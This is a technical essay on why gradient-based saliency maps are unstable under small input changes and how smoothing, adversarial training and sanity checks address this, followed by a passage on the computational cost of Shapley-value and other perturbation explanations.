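Hoffmann and colleagues moved a ProtoPNet match from a bird's head to its stomach by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers had already shown the same weakness in gradient maps, but they disagree about its cause. Some blame the method, because a gradient describes the model at a single point, and they try to smooth the explanation. Others reply that the gradient is accurate and the model really does respond differently at neighbouring points, so they try to train a smoother model.

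### Small changes that redraw a map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They computed plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT attributions before and after slightly changing the pixels. The predicted label stayed the same, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

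When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 of the 255 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 under each of the three methods. This measure is strict, since it counts a highlight that shifts by one pixel as lost, and they add that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Changes designed to disrupt a map did far more damage. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such changes moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt.

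Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made explanation maps match pictures they chose. They tested six explanation methods on the image network VGG-16, using 100 randomly chosen photographs for each. A photograph of a dog got the map of a cat, and another got a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The six methods included layer-wise relevance propagation, so the problem isn't limited to plain gradients and their averages. The gradient maps of three other networks were about as easy to manipulate.

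The designed changes are worst cases that someone has to search for. They matter most where someone has a motive to mislead, or where people act on the map, such as a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy. The result for random noise is milder but closer to ordinary use, because two scans of the same patient never match pixel for pixel.

### Curvature

A function of one variable shows how a steady output and an unsteady gradient can go together:

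$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x).$$

The output stays within 0.01 of the straight line $x$, but the ripple is so fine that it dominates the slope. From $x = 0$ to $x = 0.00314$, the output changes by about 0.003 while the slope goes from 11 to $-9$. A gradient map would show a strong positive effect at the first point and a strong negative effect at the second.

The second derivative is $-10{,}000\sin(1000x)$, so the earlier bound, largest curvature times distance, is $10{,}000 \times 0.00314 = 31.4$. The gradient actually changes by 20. High curvature allows the gradient to change a lot but doesn't guarantee that it will. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

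With many features, the Hessian $H$ plays the role of the second derivative, and a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$. Ghorbani and colleagues show that images are especially vulnerable because they have so many features. Suppose a model applies a smooth curve to a weighted sum of $d$ features, with weights of equal size that form a vector of length 1. Each weight then has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. If every feature moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, and the relative change in the gradient grows in proportion. That rise is $55\varepsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 features, and $388\varepsilon$ for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues did find the maps of CIFAR-10 pictures harder to disrupt than those of ImageNet photographs, although they also used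 a different network for each.

In that simple model, any change to the input that alters the map also changes the prediction. In deeper networks, the map can change without the prediction changing too. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest is roughly perpendicular to the direction that changes the score fastest.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how a gradient map can change while the output stays the same. The inputs that share an output value form a surface, like a contour line, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes quickly along it. For example, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ equals 0.01 everywhere on a circle of radius 0.01. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the point $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(0, 0.01)$. Moving 0.0157 along the circle from the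 first point to the second doesn't change the output, but it shifts all the importance from feature 1 to feature 2.

Their theorem limits how far the gradient can turn. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $q$ are two nearby points on the same surface, then

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature in that neighbourhood and $d(p,q)$ is the shortest distance along the surface. On the small circle the curvature is $1/0.01 = 100$, so the bound is 1.57, and the actual change is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Two images can be close together in a straight line but far apart along a curved surface, which gives the gradient more room to turn. The theorem also requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum. Where the output is saturated, the gradient is close to zero and its direction can turn freely.

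### The case against each

The case against the method is that a gradient doesn't describe what people want explained. If two photographs look the same and get the same prediction, a doctor will treat them as one case and expect one explanation. In the ripple example, the useful fact is that the output rises by about 1 when $x$ rises by 1. The slope at a single point can be anywhere between $-9$ and 11, so it is a poor guide to that overall rise. An explanation should therefore describe the model over a region, which a gradient doesn't do.

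Ghorbani and colleagues, who documented the instability, blame the model. They point out that a gradient map measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, and does so correctly both before and after the pixels change, so the two maps differ because the sensitivity differs. On this view, a smoother map would hide a fault that people should know about.

The ripple never shifts the function's output by more than 0.01, but an image has many features, and their ripples can add up. Suppose a model sums this function over 1,000 features, all at 0, and someone raises each of them by 0.00157. The straight-line part of the function adds 1.57 to the model's output, and the ripples add another 10. The slope of 11 is therefore relevant to anyone worried about deliberate tampering, while the slope of 1 is relevant to someone who wants to know which features matter across the normal range of inputs.

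### Averaging the gradient

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

In the ripple example, averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.003$, this factor is $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$. The slope then varies by 0.11 on either side of 1, compared with 10 for the plain gradient.

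The average of the gradients is also the gradient of an averaged function, here $x + 0.00011\sin(1000x)$. SmoothGrad therefore exactly describes a blurred version of the model, and how well it describes the model itself depends on the size of the change. The table starts from $x = 0$, where the plain gradient is 11 and SmoothGrad gives 1.11.

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Implied by the gradient | Implied by SmoothGrad |
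|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00314 | 0.0032 | 0.035 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The plain gradient is accurate only for the smallest change, and SmoothGrad only for the larger ones. In the other cases, each method is off by a factor of ten or more.

SmoothGrad also needs enough samples. The figure of 0.11 assumes infinitely many noisy copies, while users typically take between 10 and 50. With 50 copies in this example, the standard error of the average is about 1, as large as the trend it should reveal, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Real networks may well be easier to average than this deliberately extreme function, but too few samples can replace the gradient's instability with random variation between runs.

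### Softening the kinks

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper way to smooth. A rectified linear unit computes $\max(0, z)$, which has a sharp corner at zero. They keep the network's weights but, only while computing the explanation, replace each of these units with a softplus unit,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z}).$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the curve rounds off the original corner. They prove that $\lambda_{\max}$ is at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the network's weights, so lowering $\beta$ lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well.

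The gradient of the alarm $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ drops from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ when the input moves from $(0.49, 0.49)$ to $(0.51, 0.51)$. With a softplus unit and $\beta = 1$, the gradient only moves from $(0.505, 0.505)$ to $(0.495, 0.495)$. But at $(1, 1)$, where the original alarm's gradient is zero, the smoothed gradient is $(0.27, 0.27)$. The smoothed network also outputs 0.69 there instead of 1, so the stable map describes a different function from the original alarm.

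Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad have much the same effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a network with a single layer, the softplus gradient equals the average gradient over infinitely many noisy inputs, if the noise has a bell-shaped distribution that widens as $\beta$ falls. In the alarm at $(1,1)$, such noise would switch the hidden unit back on 27 per cent of the time, hence the 0.27. They don't prove this for deeper networks, but the two methods' maps look similar in practice.

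Smoothing with a lower $\beta$ made the maps of the altered photographs resemble the original maps again for all six methods. Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad also made manipulation much harder when the manipulator knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map directly. The two were about equally effective, but softplus smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

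### The gap that smoothing opens

These experiments show that smoothing brings stability, but not how far it takes the explanation away from the model. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm tried to measure that distance in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat a smoothed map as the gradient of a surrogate, a second model $\tilde f$ that the explanation method creates without showing it to the user. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

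$$G(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx.$$

A plain gradient map has no surrogate, so the gap is zero by definition. In the ripple example, the squared difference for SmoothGrad averages 49 over a full ripple, which is very large for a function with a trend slope of 1.

The surrogate of a real explanation method is rarely available, so the KTH researchers use the average spatial frequency of a map as a stand-in. This frequency is high when the map is grainy and low when it varies gradually from pixel to pixel. The estimated gap is the difference between the average frequencies of the smoothed map and the plain gradient map. The researchers compared two convolutional networks trained on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. One used rectified linear units, and the other used softplus units with $\beta = 0.9$ during training as well. The figures are averages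 over 1,000 images, in the study's scaled units.

| Explanation | Frequency, rectified units | Gap | Frequency, softplus units | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient map of the softplus network is less grainy than even the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary network. SmoothGrad therefore has little grain left to remove from the softplus network's map, and its gap almost vanishes. In further experiments on three datasets, one of them at two image sizes, plain gradient maps grew steadily grainier as the researchers made the units sharper. This supports the view that the model is at fault, since the researchers changed the units but not the explanation method. They also argue mathematically that grain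 reflects sharp transitions in the network, although the proof uses simplified models of networks.

The measure used in place of the gap is much weaker than the gap's definition, because shifting or rotating a map leaves its frequencies unchanged. The KTH researchers count this as an advantage, but a map highlighting the wrong side of a photograph could have a measured gap of zero. A large measured gap is good evidence that smoothing has removed something, but a small one proves little. The low figure for Integrated Gradients shows only that its maps are about as grainy as plain gradients, not that they highlight the same pixels.

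### Training a smoother model

Adversarial training makes a model's predictions resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. It finds the change to each training example that hurts the prediction most, then trains the network on the altered examples. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) starts from earlier findings that people find the gradient maps of such networks easier to interpret, and measures interpretability by how closely the map aligns with the image. It argues that the effect comes from robustness itself rather than from this particular way of training. For other networks, one has to average the gradient over many nearby points to get a meaningful map.

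A more recent test gives a less tidy result. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, first derive a bound for a model that applies a smooth curve $H$ to one weighted sum, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\, \|w\|^2\, \|x' - x\|.$$

The softplus version of the alarm reaches this limit almost exactly. Its curvature is at most $\tfrac14$, its squared weight length is 2 and the step is 0.028, so the gradient can change by at most 0.014, which is the change found above. The bound suggests that training can stabilise a map by reducing either the curvature or the weights, although the derivation doesn't extend to deep networks.

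They then trained three versions of each network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an extra block after the first stage. The block slightly blurs the network's internal feature maps and adds the result back to the originals. They compared the gradient maps on 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly.

When they added random noise to the input without changing the predicted class, the maps of the adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure than those of the ordinary networks, and the blurring block improved this further. This is input-side stability. Output-side stability, which sets the change in the map against the change in the model's scores, got worse. The measure they use, relative output stability, is the largest value near $x$ of

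$$\frac{\big\|\,(\phi(x) - \phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the division by $\phi(x)$ is separate for each pixel. Despite the name, lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
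|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, % | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, % | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy, % | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovers part of the loss, though very little on CIFAR-10, and never brings these plain gradient maps back to the level of ordinary training.

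The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the output-side measure can rise even when the map becomes steadier. Suppose a map changes by 10 per cent while the scores move by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the scores to 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.5. Some increase of this kind is likely, because adversarial training is designed to keep predictions steady. Dividing pixel by pixel could raise the ratio further. Adversarially trained networks have sparser maps, and dividing by their many near-zero values turns negligible changes into large relative ones. The result therefore shows that maps don't become steadier in proportion to the predictions, but it doesn't show that they change more.

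Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two datasets of small images and by more than 25 on ImageNette, where blurring reduced it by another four. Someone who only wants a better map of an existing classifier would end up with a less accurate classifier.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed the maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated how much they would trust the classification on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with blurring. In side-by-side comparisons, 58 per cent chose the blurred version as the easiest to understand. The students had no way to check whether the maps were right, so they were judging how convincing the maps looked.

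### Maps that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that how convincing a map looks is a poor guide to whether it depends on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. They ran the test on Inception v3 and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

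Plain gradient maps and GradCAM heat maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each rectified unit during the backward pass, barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps are clean and sharply outlined, and people readily accept them as explanations. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. An edge detector can be quick and stable, and its output often traces the object that the network recognised, but that output contains no information about the network.

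After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception, people could still make out a bird in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but the correlation between the old and new signed rankings fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Black pixels get no attribution against a black baseline, so the outline of a handwritten digit survives under any weights.

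In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks performed no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit's strokes as evidence for the prediction. If a network trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

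### Disputes over the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights but object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores poorly on that test. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation, but clearly better when the researchers covered image regions with blurred patches and checked whether the attributions matched the effect on the output.

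One of their objections is that the randomisation test can reward noise. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look that depends on how their pixel values vary together. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would produce unrelated maps before and after randomisation, and so get the best possible result on the test. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success may come from the graininess that SmoothGrad tries to remove and that a stability test penalises.

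Another objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should change only partly. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of still water, the layers above can't respond to it either, and an accurate map should leave the water blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest, and found that relevance maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake unmarked. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with their old values.

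They also relay earlier criticisms of the test. One group found that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs, which fits the collapse in signed correlation that Adebayo and colleagues had reported. Others found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the network and the task.

These objections mean that an auditor shouldn't prefer one method to another because its maps changed more under randomisation, but they largely leave intact the case for rejecting a method whose maps barely change when every weight is randomised. One objection assumes that the lower layers keep their learned weights, yet guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even after those weights were randomised. Its good results with blurred patches don't show that it depends on the model either. Covering the edges in a photograph harms almost any classifier, so a map of edges can do well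 on that test without depending on the particular classifier. Some similarity between maps is still to be expected from a sound method. Adebayo and colleagues show that even the plain gradient of a one-layer convolutional network with a random filter picks out edges, because pixels in a uniform area activate the same units and get the same value.

### Telling the two apart

Curvature is a property of the model, but describing the model by its response to tiny changes is part of the method. Rerunning the model with changes of the size the user cares about can show which is at fault in a given case. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph so that the map's focus moved from the truck to the cloud. Replacing the cloud with plain sky in both the original and altered photographs would help show whether the network had started to rely on the cloud. If the score for "trailer truck"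 falls only in the altered version, it has, and the map has exposed a fault in the model. If the score falls in neither, the map is misleading about changes of that size, even if every derivative in it is correct.

Whether to repair the model is a separate question, which depends on whether its sharp transitions help it predict. Testing this requires training a smoother network on the same data and comparing its accuracy with the original's. If the smoother network is equally accurate, the sharp transitions were unnecessary, and the new network provides stable maps without a hidden surrogate. If it is less accurate, some of the fine detail was probably useful, and a smoothed map of the original network would have hidden it.

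Existing experiments don't settle this. Adversarial training lowered accuracy, but it does more than make a network smoother. It also pushes the network to give up evidence that is useful but easy to tamper with. The softplus networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* come closer to the right comparison. But to compare maps fairly, the KTH researchers stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy, and the networks with rectified units usually reached it sooner.

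## How many model runs does a perturbation explanation need?

SmoothGrad makes a gradient map steadier but requires extra passes through the network. Perturbation explanations also become steadier with more passes, but they usually need far more than SmoothGrad does, because the number of ways to remove features doubles with each added feature.

### Counting the runs

For an input with $d$ features, occlusion needs $d + 1$ runs, one on the full input and one with each feature removed. Exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model need a run for every subset of features, or $2^d$ runs. With 20 features that is 1,048,576 runs, which take about 17 minutes at a thousand runs per second. At the same speed, 30 features would take 12 days and 40 features would take 35 years. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of runs has 15,105 digits.

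These counts assume one run per subset, which is enough if a single baseline replaces the missing features. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative that averages each subset's output over 100 reference inputs, which makes every count 100 times larger.

Sampling avoids the exponential number of runs. Suppose we divide the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. We start from the baseline, add the patches one at a time in a random order, and run the model after each. These 196 runs measure each patch's effect once, and the average of a patch's effects over many random orders approaches its Shapley value. With 100 orders, this takes about 19,600 runs.

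If a patch's effect varies between orders with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of its average over $m$ orders is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. For $\sigma = 0.2$, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.02. Reducing it to a quarter of that, 0.005, takes 16 times as many orders (1,600, or 313,600 runs).

Even this error may be too large. If the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the image, the average Shapley value of the 196 patches is $1/196 \approx 0.005$. The estimate that uses more model runs therefore has a standard error as large as the average attribution, and can only identify patches with values well above that average.

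| Explanation | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 197 forward |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | 19,600 forward |
| Shapley values, 1,600 orders | 313,600 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{196} \approx 10^{59}$ forward |

If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, 100 orders require nearly 200 times as much computation as Integrated Gradients and nearly 10,000 times as much as a plain gradient. The runs are independent, so many machines can do them at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

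### Too few samples make an explanation unstable

Sampling error makes an explanation change even when the input stays the same. Suppose two patches have Shapley values of 0.04 and 0.06, and each patch's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders. If their errors are independent, an estimate from 100 orders ranks the two patches the wrong way round about one time in four, and an estimate from 1,600 orders does so about once in 400 times. Max-sensitivity, which measures how far an explanation moves within a small radius of the input, would therefore be above zero even at a radius of zero.

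Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same numbers each time, but with the same error. Comparing results from several seeds, or reporting a standard error with each attribution, is more informative.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured the error of KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample of masks. They used tree models, whose exact Shapley values they could compute. On the dataset with the largest errors, at ten runs per feature, the version in the widely used SHAP library had a median error of 12.7 per cent of the length of the true attribution vector. Over 100 random runs, a quarter of the errors were below 9.4 per cent and a quarter above 17.3 per cent. (They report squared errors, and these figures are the square roots.)

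For image networks, RISE averages a model's scores over random masks. Cooper and colleagues note that using fewer masks makes RISE faster but its maps noisier. Nobody can know in advance how many masks an image needs. With the standard 8,000 masks, RISE took about 26 seconds per photograph on their graphics card, while a plain gradient map took 0.06 seconds.

### Choosing better samples

Choosing more informative masks can reduce the number of model runs needed. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's original sampling rule draws about 20 per cent of its samples from masks that keep or remove a single feature, and only 0.4 per cent from masks that keep 50. This rule is a heuristic based on Lundberg and Lee's regression weights. Musco and Witter instead use leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. They prove that these scores give every subset size the same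 total probability, about 1 per cent for each size from 1 to 99. Their method, Leverage SHAP, also draws each mask together with its complement, which keeps the features that the first mask removes.

They prove that a number of runs proportional to

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

is enough for the estimate $\tilde\phi$ to satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2 .$$

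The number $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive function of the mask fits the model's outputs. If the features don't interact, $\gamma$ is zero and the estimate is exact. Strong interactions, such as redundancy among many features, weaken the bound, and in Musco and Witter's experiments the error grew with $\gamma$.

On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the library's KernelSHAP. On the dataset mentioned above, the median error fell from 12.7 to 9.6 per cent of the vector's length. Drawing masks in complementary pairs helped more, cutting the squared error to roughly a quarter or less at every sample size tested. The proof doesn't strictly cover the version used in the experiments, which fixes how many masks of each size it draws.

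Better sampling can't reduce the number of runs much below one per feature, because a regression with $d$ unknown attributions needs about $d$ measurements. For 50,176 separate pixels that is still about 50,000 runs. Using fewer requires an assumption about the input or the model.

### Removing groups of features

The simplest assumption is that a user doesn't need separate attributions for neighbouring features. A photograph divided into ten segments has only 1,024 subsets of segments, so computing exact Shapley values takes about a twentieth as many runs as sampling 100 orders of 196 patches, and the values have no sampling error. But the attributions can't show which part of a segment mattered.

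Cooper and colleagues' Hierarchical Perturbation covers large regions first, then searches for fine detail by dividing only those that score at least midway between the lowest and highest values on the map so far. This assumes that covering a large region reveals any important part inside it. If a region contains evidence both for and against a class, the two effects can cancel and the region may never be divided.

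On photographs from the MS-COCO collection, the method took 0.94 seconds per image, about 27 times faster than RISE but about 16 times slower than a plain gradient. Its maps were similar in quality to RISE's. They scored slightly better when the researchers revealed pixels in order of importance (0.68 against 0.65, where higher is better) and slightly worse when they deleted pixels in that order (0.43 against 0.40, where lower is better).

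The method is deterministic, so repeated runs on one image give the same map. It could still be unstable between similar images, because a tiny change to an image can move a region across the threshold and change which parts the method examines.

### Exact values for decision trees

Decision trees allow exact Shapley values without listing every subset. Suppose a single baseline stands for missing features. For a given input, each leaf of the tree that some mask can reach has a set of $a$ features that the mask must keep and a set of $b$ features that it must remove, while the others don't matter. If the leaf's value is 1, it contributes

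$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each feature that must be present, and

$$-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each feature that must be absent. Other leaf values scale these amounts, and the Shapley values are the sums over the leaves.

In the example of the alarm that either of two detectors can trigger, both detectors respond. One decision tree for this alarm checks detector 1 first, sounds the alarm if detector 1 responds, and otherwise checks detector 2. The first leaf requires detector 1 to be present, so it contributes 1 to detector 1. The second leaf requires detector 2 to be present and detector 1 to be absent, so it contributes $\tfrac12$ to detector 2 and $-\tfrac12$ to detector 1. Each detector's total is $\tfrac12$, as before.

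Linearity lets us add up the values for the separate trees in an ensemble. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, also uses the structure of trees to avoid sampling. How exact it is depends on what the user assumes about missing features.

### What the hardness proofs show

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) ask for which models exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They represent missing features by averaging the model's output over those features' possible values. They prove that if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor.

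The proof relies on the fact that a Shapley value depends only on totals over all subsets of each size. For features that are 0 or 1 and an input of all ones, let $V_k$ be the sum of the subset values over all subsets of size $k$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ is 1. For any $z > 0$,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} z^k V_k = (1+z)^d\,\mathbb{E}_z[f],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ is the model's average output when each $p_j$ becomes $(p_j + z)/(1+z)$. For the two-detector alarm with $p_1 = p_2 = \tfrac12$, both sides equal $0.75 + 2z + z^2$. The average output is therefore 0.75 with no reading known, the two averages with one reading known add up to 2, and the output with both known is 1.

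In general, computing the average output for $d+1$ different values of $z$ gives $d+1$ linear equations, which determine all the totals. Finding the totals once with a feature fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, then comparing them, gives that feature's Shapley value. This replaces an exponential number of subset values with a few averages, provided the averages are easy to compute.

The computation is easy for a decision tree, because the probability of reaching each leaf is a product of simple probabilities. It is also easy for linear regression and tree ensembles. For logistic regression it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. The same holds for neural networks with sigmoid units, since a single such unit is a logistic regression.

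For logistic regression, this result concerns the predicted probability. Users can avoid the problem by explaining the score before it is converted to a probability, because that score is linear and its Shapley values take almost no computation.

Computing SHAP values can be hard even for trivial models if the features aren't assumed to be independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that it can be NP-hard for a model that simply returns the value of one feature, if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which the others are independent once one of them is known. It is #P-hard if the training data themselves serve as the distribution. The problem TreeSHAP was meant to solve, which uses a distribution estimated from the tree, is therefore hard too. They also give an example where TreeSHAP is wrong.

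The proofs concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out estimates with a fixed margin of error. If the output lies between 0 and 1, a feature's effect in any order lies between $-1$ and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, about 18,400 random orders are then enough to put the estimate for any one feature within 0.02 of the truth with 95 per cent probability. This number doesn't depend on the number of features or the kind of model, although each order needs more runs when there are more features.

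Estimating an attribution to within a fixed percentage of its true value is harder, because it requires distinguishing an attribution of zero from an extremely small one. Musco and Witter note that this kind of approximation is NP-hard in general, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) also reports non-approximability results. Sampling can therefore find the large attributions of an arbitrary model with a predictable number of model runs, but no known method can do the same for all the small ones.

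### Searching for a few interactions in long texts

A text can have hundreds of words, and language models depend heavily on how words combine. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one number score both "never" and "fails" as positive, and miss that the two words are positive only together. But examining every combination soon becomes impossible, since a text of 128 sentences has 341,376 groups of three sentences.

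SPEX finds important groups without listing them all. It writes the output for a subset $S$ as a sum over all groups $T$ of features:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

For the alarm that either detector can trigger, $F$ is 0.75 for the empty group and $-0.25$ for each of $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. SPEX assumes that $F$ is sparse, meaning that only a few of its $2^d$ values are far from zero.

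SPEX chooses its masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into bins. When a bin contains just one large coefficient, SPEX changes the masks in a planned way and records the coefficient's sign each time. The sequence of signs identifies the group of inputs that the coefficient belongs to. An error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, recovers the group even if some signs are wrong. Simple formulas then convert the coefficients into Shapley values and many other attributions without further model runs.

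With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the number of masks is about

$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log d,$$

so going from 100 to 1,000 features adds only half as many again. The starting cost is high, though. For 100 features, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put it at about 20,000 runs.

SPEX predicted a language model's outputs on randomly masked texts up to about 20 per cent better than methods that ignore interactions. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the set people had marked as necessary for the answer. The accuracy test randomly masks about half of the text each time, so a good score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of the effect of removing a single word.

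ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by also assuming that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the groups left after dropping one member usually do too. Butler and colleagues found that this held for more than 80 per cent of such smaller groups in the examples they checked. Boosted decision trees learn these nested patterns from relatively little data, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output from the mask, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of their tests.

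Running time fell by less than the number of runs, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and five for CLIP, a larger model that matches images with captions. ProxySPEX needs more computation outside the model than SPEX, so its advantage is greatest when each run of the model takes a lot of computation.

Both assumptions can fail. An alarm that sounds when an odd number of its three detectors respond has a large coefficient for the group of three but none for any pair or single detector. SPEX could find that coefficient, but boosted trees have no smaller pattern to start from. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do badly on such functions. An alarm that any one of ten detectors can trigger isn't sparse, because all 1,023 groups of detectors have the same coefficient, $-1/1024$.

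### Making each run cheaper

Another approach keeps the number of runs but reduces the computation in each one. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) study a language model that answers a question using supplied documents. They remove one passage at a time and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. With 100 sentences, this takes 100 runs on 99 sentences each, so the model processes 9,900 sentences to explain one answer.

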